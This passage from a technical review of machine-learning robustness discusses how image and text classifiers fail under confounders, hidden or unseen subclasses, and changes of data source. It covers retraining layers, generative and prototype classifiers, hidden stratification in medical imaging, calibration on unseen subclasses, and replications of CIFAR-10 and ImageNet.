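| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| Whole network | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| Embedding layer (the earliest) | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 39.8 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 36.9 |

Lee and colleagues attribute this to what changes in each case. A new hospital brings different lighting, which affects the low-level features that the earliest layers compute. A new subclass has different parts and shapes, so features deeper in the network have to change. In a balanced version of Waterbirds, the birds and backgrounds look the same as before, and only the link between the features and the label changes. Retraining the whole network on a small dataset risks overwriting useful parts of it. They prove that when the new inputs differ from the old ones in only a few directions,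 retraining just the first layer of a two-layer network can reach zero error where retraining both layers cannot.

This is better evidence than the balancing experiment on whether ERM features suffice, because the network gets examples of the new subclasses. If ERM features had been enough for Living-17, refitting the last layer should have worked about as well as retraining a middle block. It worked less well, so ERM features appear to suffice for confounders but not fully for subclasses.

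The comparison requires labelled examples of the new data, so it measures how easily a network adapts rather than how well it performs without adaptation. Only one of the nine shifts is a clear change of data source. The gaps between layers on the two WILDS datasets were smaller with a different optimizer. The Living-17 networks started from ImageNet weights, and all 68 subclasses are ImageNet classes, so these networks had already been trained on gorillas and chimpanzees, for example, as separate classes.

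### Generative classifiers

Most methods in Yang and colleagues' benchmark change how much each example counts, which requires group labels, unequal classes or a guess at the groups. Li and colleagues' generative classifiers instead change what the network has to predict, so they can help even when there is nothing to rebalance.

For images, they use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures of a given class. To classify a picture $x$, they add random noise $\epsilon$ to get a noisy version $x_t$, let the model estimate the noise under each possible class, and pick the class with the smallest error:

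$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y} \; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon, t}\, \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon \rVert^2.$$

Here $t$ sets the amount of noise, and the average is over 100 noise samples per class on the two-class image datasets. The scores below are worst-group accuracies, except the Camelyon17 score, which is accuracy at an unseen hospital. Li and colleagues trained all classifiers from scratch and chose settings without information about the shift.

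| Dataset | ERM | Best of three other methods | Generative classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| CivilComments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |
| FMoW | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |

The Waterbirds score depends partly on outside data, because the diffusion model works on images compressed by a pretrained network. Replacing that network with a simple compression fitted to Waterbirds alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 61.7%, still almost twice that of ERM. On Camelyon17, the same replacement raised accuracy from 90.8% to 93.8%, so pretraining does not explain the gain at the new hospital.

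Architecture and model size could also matter, since a diffusion model is much larger than a ResNet-50. Li and colleagues checked this on CivilComments by training the same Transformer with different objectives. Predicting the label from the text gave 35.7% worst-group accuracy, predicting the text and then the label gave 35.4%, and predicting the text given the label gave 61.4%. Learning to model text was therefore not enough, and the gain came from modelling each class separately.

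Li and colleagues also tested Living-17 and Entity-30 with their original split into seen and unseen subclasses. At a given accuracy on seen subclasses, the generative classifiers were more accurate on unseen ones than the ordinary networks that Santurkar and colleagues had trained. This advantage was much larger on Entity-30 than on Living-17. Generative classifiers helped with confounders, a new hospital and unseen subclasses, which is unusual among the methods here.

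On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative models were also more accurate on familiar data, and their worst-group accuracy rose about as much as their higher overall accuracy would predict. On CelebA and CivilComments, they did better on the worst group than ordinary models with the same overall accuracy. Only the CelebA and CivilComments results indicate a specific resistance to the shift. In simulations with normally distributed features, a generative classifier ignored the spurious feature when the core feature was consistent within each class, but did worse than an ordinary classifier when the core feature was noisy. This suggests that the benefit depends on how consistent the core feature is. Generative classifiers are also very slow to use because they run the model many times for every class.

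### Ensembles of prototypes

To and colleagues go back to a fixed feature extractor trained with ERM, but replace the last layer with something more flexible than a linear classifier. A prototype is a point in the feature space that represents a class. If $f(x)$ is the feature vector of a picture, $p_y$ the prototype of class $y$, and $D$ a scaled distance, the predicted probability of the class is

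$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-D(f(x), p_y))}{\sum_{i} \exp(-D(f(x), p_i))}.$$

To and colleagues train 15 prototypes per class, one after another, and average their predictions. They train each prototype on a different random, class-balanced part of the validation data, and add a penalty that discourages prototypes of the same class from pointing in similar directions. Different prototypes should then represent different subgroups, such as gulls over water and ducks on land, without the need for subgroup labels.

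They added the ensemble to two kinds of ERM network, the standard one from the earlier benchmark and one that they trained for longer and, on images, with stronger augmentation (random changes to the training pictures). These are the worst-group accuracies without group labels:

| Dataset | Standard ERM | With prototypes | Longer-trained ERM | With prototypes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 91.0 | 77.9 | 94.1 |
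| CelebA | 57.6 | 81.9 | 66.5 | 84.6 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 69.3 | 66.5 | 70.9 |
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 | 87.9 | 86.4 | 88.1 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| Living-17 | 48.0 | 54.0 | 53.3 | 63.0 |

The gains extend to attribute imbalance and attribute generalization, where the methods in the earlier benchmark had hardly improved on ERM. Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. On ImageNetBG, longer training and stronger augmentation alone bring the score to 86.4%, and the prototypes add only 1.7 points. On NICO++, the scores are exactly 33.3% and 50.0% with no variation between runs, so the worst group probably has only a handful of test images, and one or two of them could account for the whole gain. The Waterbirds scores also benefit from the balanced validation set, as DFR's did.

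The Living-17 result is more interesting because the prototypes added 9.7 points to the longer-trained network with the features held fixed, even though the validation pictures came only from the source subclasses. (To and colleagues reuse Yang and colleagues' training and validation sets, which together have 44,200 pictures, exactly 1,300 for each of the 34 source subclasses.) The ordinary last layer had therefore not used some useful information about the held-out animals. This is another reason to doubt that the classifier plays no part under attribute generalization. It is also compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding, since better features and better use of existing features can both help.

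Those features may come largely from pretraining. The ERM score of 48.0% appears to be a worst-class accuracy. Yang and colleagues' networks had a worst-class accuracy of 5.7%, and the training settings alone are unlikely to explain so large a difference. To and colleagues write that they use a pretrained ResNet-50 for image data. If this includes Living-17, the network had probably already learned to recognize the held-out animals from their ImageNet labels. It then only had to place a familiar animal in the right broad class, which is much easier than recognizing a kind of ape it has never seen.

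## Tests on hidden and unseen subclasses

ImageNet's labels identify which apes in Living-17 are gorillas, but most datasets don't label subclasses. A class can then contain unrecognized subsets, and a model can fail on one while its overall score stays high. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It can be dangerous in medicine, because serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones.

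### Subclasses that nobody labelled

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined three X-ray tasks. For hip fractures and for abnormal bones and joints, they used subclass labels from a radiologist. For collapsed lungs, the radiologist looked for a pattern in the model's mistakes, then labelled the subclasses that the pattern suggested. The hip scores below are sensitivities, the share of real fractures that the model found. The other scores are AUCs, the probability that the model scores a random case with the condition higher than a random case without it.

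| Task (overall score) | Subclass | Share of class | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hip fracture (0.981) | Cervical | 13% | 0.911 |
| | Subtle | 6% | 0.900 |
| | Subtrochanteric | 5% | 0.957 |
| Abnormal bone or joint (0.91) | Metal hardware | 11% | 0.98 |
| | Degenerative disease | 43% | 0.76 |
| Collapsed lung (0.87) | With chest drain | 80% | 0.94 |
| | Without chest drain | 20% | 0.77 |

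Rarity explains only part of this. Metal hardware is uncommon but easy to see, and it has the highest score in its task. Degenerative disease has the lowest, even though it is common. Its signs are subtle, and only 60% of such cases are labeled abnormal in the dataset. Bad labels are therefore another cause of poor subclass accuracy, along with the inherent hardness and imbalance in Sohoni and colleagues' theory.

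The collapsed-lung result is the most worrying because a chest drain is the usual treatment, so the patients without one still need help. The drain is also a confounder. Hidden stratification can therefore occur with any of the three kinds of shift, since it depends only on whether anyone has labelled the groups.

Subclasses can also overlap with patient characteristics. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined mammograms and found that architectural distortion (a disturbance in the pattern of breast tissue) raised the risk of a missed abnormality, even after adjustment for breast density, race and age. Density and race were not significantly associated with missed abnormalities, though density did affect false alarms.

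### Finding hidden groups by clustering

Labelling subclasses by hand is slow, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also clustered their networks' features. Among images of collapsed lungs, 84% of those in a low-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 17% in a high-error cluster. On the bone and joint images, the clusters hardly separated the known subclasses.

Sohoni and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, GEORGE:

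1. Train a network with ERM on the ordinary class labels.
2. Take each example's features from just before the last layer and compress them to fewer dimensions.
3. Cluster each class separately. Standard clustering often overlooks small groups, so the procedure deliberately makes too many clusters and then discards the spurious ones.
4. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups, and keep the version with the best validation accuracy on its worst cluster.

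GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Group DRO with the true labels reached 89.3% on CelebA, so GEORGE achieved only part of the possible gain. One cluster contained 88% of the blond men, who made up just 14% of that cluster. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered embeddings from a large pretrained model, blond men made up 93% of their cluster, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. But the ERM features worked better on the other datasets.

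They also built a benchmark without a deliberate confounder, in which a model decides whether a handwritten digit is below five and the subclasses are the ten digits. They removed 95% of the 8s, so that 8s made up only 1.2% of their class. ERM still classified 93.9% of the worst digit correctly. On Waterbirds, ERM scored only 63.3% on waterbirds on land, although they are less rare, at 5% of their class. Rarity did much less harm without a misleading background, but handwritten digits are also easier to classify than birds.

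In a dataset of skin lesions, nearly half the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to recognize. Clustering separated these from the rest, and in most runs it also found a group of benign lesions, most of which had needed a biopsy. ERM had an AUC of 0.957 overall but 0.875 on the biopsy group. Retraining made almost no difference to that group, where GEORGE reached 0.876 and group DRO with the true labels reached 0.875. Since even the true labels didn't help, the difficulty probably lies in the lesions themselves rather than in their share of the training data.

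Clusters can still be useful for measurement. On Waterbirds, the ERM network's accuracy was 97.3% on average, 76.8% on the worst cluster and 63.3% on the true worst group, so measuring accuracy by cluster revealed the problem but understated it.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used clustering only to monitor a classifier. They combined each image's CLIP embedding with the classifier's prediction and sorted the images into 15 clusters, without using the true labels. On chest X-rays, accuracy was below 60% in some clusters and around 90% in most. When they grouped the same images by 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses, no group had accuracy that low.

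On skin lesions, they found a cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant images with 5% accuracy, so at least 680 of the errors were false positives. The accuracy may be this low partly because the predictions help to form the clusters. A cluster may therefore consist largely of images classified as malignant, and most such classifications are wrong when malignant lesions are rare. However, the clusters matched visible features such as colour and size fairly well, so they were not just lists of errors. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) extends this work and concludes that subgroup discovery systematically exposes performance gaps in both artificial and real settings.

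A doctor may know that a classifier does badly on one cluster of images without knowing what those images have in common. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, therefore predict named properties from each image, such as age group or image quality, and calibrate the predictions on a small labelled set. When they added these properties to the prototype ensembles of To and colleagues, worst-group accuracy on skin lesions rose from 39.1% to 49.4%. When they added them to DFR on chest X-rays, it fell from 77.7% to 74.5%. Using named properties makes the groups readable but limits the search to properties that someone thought to list.

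### Subclasses missing from training

Clustering can't find a group that has no training examples. For BREEDS, Santurkar and colleagues trained several networks from scratch on the source subclasses and tested them on the target subclasses. They then retrained only the last layer on target images. These are average accuracies for a ResNet-50:

| Benchmark | Seen subclasses | Unseen subclasses | Unseen, after retraining the last layer |
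| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Living-17 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 86.0 |
| Nonliving-26 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 76.6 |
| Entity-13 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 79.3 |
| Entity-30 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 77.6 |

Yang and colleagues' ERM networks, also trained from scratch, averaged only 27.7% on the unseen subclasses of Living-17. The very low scores in their benchmark are therefore probably due to the training recipe as well as the shift.

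Santurkar and colleagues also gave their best model the same two-way choices as the crowdworkers, who had done well on unseen subclasses. The model beat the workers on seen subclasses but did worse on unseen ones. The comparison slightly favors the workers, because most of them presumably knew some of the unseen subclasses, such as gorillas, before the task.

Changes to training helped little. Randomly erasing part of each training picture gave a ResNet-18 an accuracy of 59.6% on the unseen subclasses of Living-17, against 58.2% for standard training, a difference within the margin of error. Adding random noise lowered accuracy to 46.2%. Training on pictures with altered textures, which pushes a network to rely on shape, lowered it to 44.0%, so texture may be useful for recognizing new subclasses. Adversarial training, which uses pictures with small changes chosen to cause the most error,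 made little difference by itself.

Retraining the last layer helped far more. On Living-17, it recovered about 28 of the 34 points lost, though this figure is slightly inflated because Santurkar and colleagues chose the learning rate by test accuracy. They also compared easier and harder splits of the subclasses. Accuracy on unseen subclasses differed widely between these splits before retraining but was similar afterwards. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to arise because the last layer puts the new animals on the wrong side of a boundary, even though the features could separate them.

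However, the features are not fully adequate, since networks trained from start to finish on the target subclasses did better still. Retraining the last layer can recover most of the lost performance but not all of it, which is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that a middle block is the best part to retrain on Living-17.

### Confidence on unseen subclasses

A classifier that fails on a new subclass would be less dangerous if it also became less confident. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, tested this with five architectures trained from scratch. Confidence here is the probability that a model assigns to its chosen class. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. To measure the departure from this ideal, Su and colleagues sort $n$ predictions into 15 bins by confidence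 and compute the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{15} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$, $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the number of predictions, the accuracy and the average confidence in bin $b$. The results below are for a ResNet-50, or the smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. ImageNet-25 has 25 broad classes, and the classes in the iNaturalist test are 25 biological orders.

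| Dataset | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen | Confidence, seen | Confidence, unseen | ECE, unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7 | 44.8 | 90.9 | 78.5 | 33.8 |
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0 | 60.7 | 93.4 | 82.3 | 21.7 |
| Living-17 | 89.2 | 56.8 | 93.4 | 84.4 | 27.6 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0 | 45.3 | 88.1 | 71.8 | 26.5 |
| iNaturalist | 76.2 | 63.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 19.3 |

Across all the architectures, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on the first four datasets and by 7 to 13 on iNaturalist. Confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points. On the unseen animals in Living-17, the ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 57% and an average confidence of 84%.

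Models are often somewhat overconfident when test data change, so Su and colleagues compared unseen subclasses with corrupted images. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to pictures of seen subclasses, then interpolated to find the strength that reduced accuracy as much as the subclass shift did. At equal accuracy loss, corruption lowered the ResNet-50's confidence by 17.3 points on average, and subclass shift lowered it by 9.9. The difference appeared on all four datasets in the comparison, though on iNaturalist they could match only three corruptions. This may be because corruption removes evidence for every class, whereas a sharp picture of an unfamiliar animal can contain strong evidence for the wrong class.

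Temperature scaling, a standard repair that divides a model's raw scores by a constant to make it less confident, helped only partly. Fitting the constant on seen subclasses reduced the calibration error on the unseen subclasses of Living-17 from 27.6 to 19.6 points. Fitting it on the unseen subclasses would remove most of the error, but applying it would require knowing which images belong to them. Low confidence does not identify these images reliably. A confidence threshold that flags 5% of seen-subclass images caught only 12% to 16% of unseen-subclass images on ImageNet-25 and the two BREEDS tasks, and 6% on iNaturalist.

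### Why densely sampled classes suffer less

The iNaturalist orders have 137 seen species each on average, while the classes in Living-17 have two seen subclasses. ImageNet-25 has both extremes, which makes it possible to compare classes within one dataset:

| Class | Seen subclasses | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 117 | 98.7 | 96.0 |
| Bird | 34 | 97.7 | 91.3 |
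| Fish | 11 | 94.3 | 81.3 |
| Vegetable | 11 | 93.3 | 49.7 |
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0 | 5.3 |
| Fungus | 1 | 70.9 | 17.3 |

With 117 kinds of dog in the training set, a new kind is likely to resemble one of them. The variety also favors learning features that dogs have in common. A network trained on only three kinds of big cat can classify its training pictures correctly by learning the coat pattern of each.

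Dogs have another advantage in this dataset. Their 117 subclasses are nearly a third of the 383 in training, and Su and colleagues did not rebalance the classes. A network that defaults to "dog" when its prediction is uncertain will classify many unfamiliar dogs correctly for that reason alone. Su and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment that varied the number of subclasses per class while keeping the number of training images per class fixed. Accuracy on unseen subclasses rose from 26.1% with one seen subclass per class to 35.9% with two, 44.4% with three and 45.8% with four. Calibration error was higher on unseen subclasses than on seen ones, but the gap shrank from 30.6 to 22.6 points.

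Diversity therefore helps even without more images. Other factors also matter, since fish and vegetables have the same number of seen subclasses but very different accuracy on unseen ones. Diversity alone may not explain the small loss on iNaturalist either, because species within an order may resemble each other more than the subclasses of a broad ImageNet class do.

### Whether an unseen subclass is really unseen

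The networks in these main tests started from random weights, so they had never been trained on the held-out subclasses. Many classifiers in use start from a pretrained network, and an "unseen" subclass may then be unlabeled in the current task but present in the pretraining data. The ImageNet-pretrained networks that Lee and colleagues tested on Living-17 had this problem. CLIP was almost certainly trained on captioned web images of the same animals, which would explain why adding group names to the class descriptions helped it so much on that benchmark.

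ImageNet-25 allows a cleaner test of pretraining because its unseen subclasses come from a larger version of ImageNet and are not among the standard 1,000 classes. Su and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on those 1,000 classes, kept its features fixed, and compared it with the network trained from scratch. Pretraining narrowed the accuracy gap between seen and unseen subclasses only from 30.3 to 28.0 points. It narrowed the gap in calibration error more, from 19.2 to 12.8 points, because the pretrained network's confidence fell further on unseen subclasses.

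General visual pretraining thus did little to improve accuracy when it didn't include labels for the held-out subclasses. This strengthens the suspicion that pretrained networks score well on Living-17 partly because they were already trained on these animals. A direct test would remove the 34 target subclasses from ImageNet, pretrain on the rest, and compare the result with ordinary pretraining.

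### New subclasses inside a minority group

A confounder benchmark can also contain a subclass shift. Jo, Kim and Chae, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, changed the composition of the smallest group in Waterbirds and CelebA. In their version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test set. In their version of CelebA, none of the blond men wear glasses in training and all of them do in the test set.

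Group DRO guards against a change in the proportions of the groups but takes the distribution within each group as fixed. Jo and colleagues also let each example's features $z(x)$ move a limited distance in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\Big[\max_{\|z' - z(x)\| \le \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} \ell\big(h_\theta(z'), y\big)\Big].$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the last layer, $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, and $\epsilon$ sets the overall caution. The allowed distance is larger for small groups because their few examples may represent them badly. With the original Waterbirds counts, the distance is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

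The table gives worst-group accuracy for this method and four others that use group labels. LISA trains on mixtures of examples, and PDE starts with a small group-balanced set and gradually adds data.

| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, shifted | CelebA | CelebA, shifted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 91.7 | 89.3 | 59.8 |
| LISA | 89.2 | 79.1 | 89.3 | 60.6 |
| DFR | 90.2 | 89.2 | 80.7 | 50.3 |
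| PDE | 90.3 | 84.4 | 91.0 | 56.3 |
| Hierarchical method | 90.8 | 93.7 | 90.4 | 72.1 |

Two methods appear to do better on the shifted Waterbirds than on the original. Jo and colleagues trace this to errors in the original labels, which count three species of landbird as waterbirds. With those labels corrected, group DRO scored 94.1% on the original mix and 2.4 points lower on the shifted one, while the hierarchical method dropped by 1.4 points.

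The losses on CelebA are far larger, between 18 and 35 points. The Waterbirds training set still shows seabirds on water with the right label, so the seabirds in the test are not entirely new. In CelebA, however, removing blond men with glasses from the minority group in training adds a second confounder. Every remaining man with glasses belongs to the "not blond" class, so a network can learn that glasses on a man rule out blond hair.

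## Replicated datasets and hospital data as evidence on source shift

A change of source can alter only who collected the images, when and how, while the mix of subclasses stays the same. The cleanest evidence on its effect comes from dataset replication, in which researchers repeat an existing dataset's collection procedure and test old models on the new images. Hospital data are harder to interpret because hospitals also differ in how many of their patients are ill.

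### Repeating the collection of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built the test set now known as CIFAR-10.1 in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). The original images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, where each picture has one of about 75,000 search keywords. Recht and colleagues looked up the keyword of every CIFAR-10 image, kept the 25 most common in each class, and drew new pictures under those keywords in the same proportions. This step matters because the most common keyword for "airplane" is "stealth_bomber", so a replica full of airliners would have added subclass shift to the comparison.

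One author then picked about 9,000 candidates by following the original labelling instructions, and another removed the unclear ones. After a search for near-duplicates, about 2,000 images remained.

Every model did worse on the new images. A larger follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), found accuracy drops of 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points for ImageNet-v2, a replica of ImageNet. At these sample sizes, chance would change accuracy by only about one point in either direction.

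Tuning models to the old test images over the years does not seem to explain the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, because the newest models should then have lost the most, and they lost the least. Old test images that closely resemble training images raised the old scores only slightly. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) tested models on a version of the CIFAR-10 test set without such near-duplicates, and the error rate rose by only 0.41 points on average. It rose by 0.36 points for a Wide ResNet, a widely used network, whereas the same architecture lost 6.2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.1.

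### Harder images or different ones

New images may be harder for any classifier, or they may differ from the old ones in ways that a classifier could learn from examples. The distinction matters for group robustness because training on both sources should close the accuracy gap if the new images are only different, but a gap will remain if they are harder.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of pure difficulty. Each image has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each classifier $j$ has a skill $s_j$. If the chance of a correct answer depends only on skill minus difficulty, through the normal cumulative distribution function $\Phi$, the accuracy of classifier $j$ is

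$$\text{acc}_j = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right).$$

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_j)$ should fall by the same amount for every classifier. The scores for CIFAR-10.1 fit this remarkably well:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Points lost | Fall in $\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc})$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 0.45 |
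| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 4.1 | 0.42 |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 0.45 |

The best network loses about a quarter as many points as the weakest method, yet the estimated change in difficulty is about the same for both. Recht and colleagues present the model only as one possible explanation, and it doesn't rule out others. All these classifiers were trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, so an unfamiliar property of the new images could also have hurt them all to a similar degree.

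Adding part of the new test set to the training data did not eliminate the drop in accuracy. This suggests that the new images are harder, although the new test set has only 2,000 images, which leaves few to train on. But people were about as accurate on the new images that were most difficult for the models as on the corresponding old ones, so whatever makes these images hard for the models does not seem to make them hard for people.

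A better test is to train on each source and evaluate on all of them. CIFAR-10.2 allows this because Lu and colleagues released it with both a training set and a test set. Their paper, "Harder or Different?", examines whether replicated data is harder than the original or only different from it.

An older experiment shows how to read such a comparison. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained classifiers to find pictures containing cars in six datasets and tested each classifier on all six. These are the scores for two of the datasets, in average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks car pictures above the rest:

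| Trained on | Tested on PASCAL VOC | Tested on ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 43.9 |
| ImageNet | 36.0 | 57.4 |

Both classifiers do better on ImageNet than on PASCAL VOC, so the PASCAL VOC task is harder. The classifier trained on ImageNet also beats the one trained on PASCAL VOC by 13.5 points on ImageNet, so ImageNet must have some peculiarities that a classifier can learn from it but not from PASCAL VOC.

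Some evidence suggests that the images in CIFAR-10.2 are harder than those in CIFAR-10. *Deephys* (2023) reports accuracy about 10% lower on CIFAR-10.2, even though individual neurons respond to almost identical features in the two datasets. An inspection of the errors found many mislabelled and difficult images in CIFAR-10.2. Wrong labels limit measured accuracy regardless of the training method. They may have entered during manual selection, since *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) notes that CIFAR-10.2 had different annotators from CIFAR-10.1 and attributes the shift in both to changes in human filtering.

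### How noisy selection makes a replica harder

The best evidence on how filtering affects difficulty comes from ImageNet-v2. Crowdworkers saw grids of candidate photographs and selected those that showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. Recht and colleagues used it to build three test sets from the same pool of candidates, all with correct labels:

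| Test set | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy from ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Choosing different images from the same pool thus changed accuracy by about 14 points. The first version was meant as the replica, and its selection frequency is close to the original images' 0.71. Matching this frequency should have made the two datasets equally difficult, so the loss of nearly 12 points was puzzling.

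Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching had caused much of the loss. About ten workers rated each image, so the measured frequency was noisy, and this noise affects a filtered dataset differently from an unfiltered pool.

Suppose all pictures are either clear or doubtful, and that 90% of workers would select a clear one and 60% a doubtful one. Clear pictures make up 90% of the original dataset but half of the candidate pool. Ten workers rate each picture, and the researchers match originals and candidates that each got eight votes. A clear picture gets exactly eight votes 19.4% of the time, and a doubtful one 12.1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an eight-vote picture is 94% likely to be clear if it comes from the original dataset, but only 62% likely if it comes from the pool. If a very large number of workers rated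 the matched pictures, the average selection frequency would be 88% for the originals and 78% for the candidates. The replica is therefore harder, even though its pictures were matched to the originals by vote count.

Engstrom and colleagues derive a formula for a smoother version of this example. If true selection frequency $s$ follows a Beta$(\alpha, \beta)$ distribution in the pool and a Beta$(\alpha+1, \beta)$ distribution in the original, and $n$ workers rate each image, the replica has the distribution

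$$p_{\text{replica}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\, p_{\text{original}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\, p_{\text{pool}}(s).$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, the replica is a mixture with 71% weight on the intended distribution and 29% on the unfiltered pool. The bias shrinks as workers are added, but some remains for any finite number of workers.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers rate each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the replica, although the replica had scored slightly higher in the first ratings. After adjusting for this difference, they estimated that it explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points lost, leaving 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. Two less complete corrections left 5.7 and 4.6 points, so the figure depends on the statistical model. Their model doesn't account for some workers selecting more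 readily than others, which they say would probably explain more of the gap. Workers' standards may also have changed in the years between the two collections.

Most of the ImageNet-v2 drop therefore seems to come from images that people also find less clear. The same correction does not apply to CIFAR-10.1, whose makers matched exact keywords and used their own judgement instead of votes. But in both cases, an accuracy gap between two sources does not by itself show a failure of robustness, because one source may contain harder pictures.

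### Recognizing the source

Even carefully collected datasets are easy to tell apart. Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 datasets an image came from, using 1,000 training images from each. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Differences in subject matter explain part of this, since some datasets contain mostly scenes and others single objects. But accuracy was still 61%, against 20% for guessing, when they used only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. One dataset had more side views, for example, and another had more racing cars.

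Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with modern networks and much larger datasets. They trained a network on a million images each from YFCC, CC and DataComp, three collections of internet images. It classified new images by source with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Even a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

A control experiment showed that the networks did not simply memorize their training images. When Liu and He randomly divided a single dataset into several pretend sources, the task quickly became impossible as they added images, whereas with real sources more images improved accuracy. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) describes some of the differences a network could use. YFCC comes from Flickr and has many outdoor scenes and pictures of people together, while DataComp tends to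 show fewer kinds of object per image. The date of collection can also matter. In *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data* (2025), Pégeot, Feillet and colleagues assembled Flickr images from 14 years to study how the appearance of 107 classes changes.

Ordinary embeddings can contain a good deal of information about where an image came from, even when the network was not trained to identify the source. Liu and He also trained a network on the pooled images without any labels, fixed its features, and fitted a linear classifier to them. The classifier identified the source correctly 78% of the time.

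The data source gives a network no shortcut as long as every source has the same proportion of each class. When the proportions differ, the source helps predict the label on the training data, and the network's features may already encode it.

### When the hospital predicts the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found such a case in chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, the study behind the metal tokens mentioned earlier. They used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

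A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was correct on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The tokens that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right were an easy clue, but the hospital could be identified without them. In a sample of NIH images, nearly three quarters of the image regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

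Pooling the training data from NIH and Mount Sinai hardly improved the detection of pneumonia. Within each hospital, the network trained on both had an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, compared with 0.802 and 0.750 for networks trained on one hospital alone. Its AUC on new images from the two hospitals together was 0.931, which made it look much better at detecting pneumonia than it was within either hospital.

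The high pooled AUC comes from comparisons between hospitals. AUC is computed over pairs of one case with pneumonia and one without, and in roughly 73% of the pooled pairs, the pneumonia case comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A rule that ranks patients only by hospital, with Mount Sinai above NIH, orders all of these pairs correctly. Most of the remaining pairs are ties, which count half. Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for this rule.

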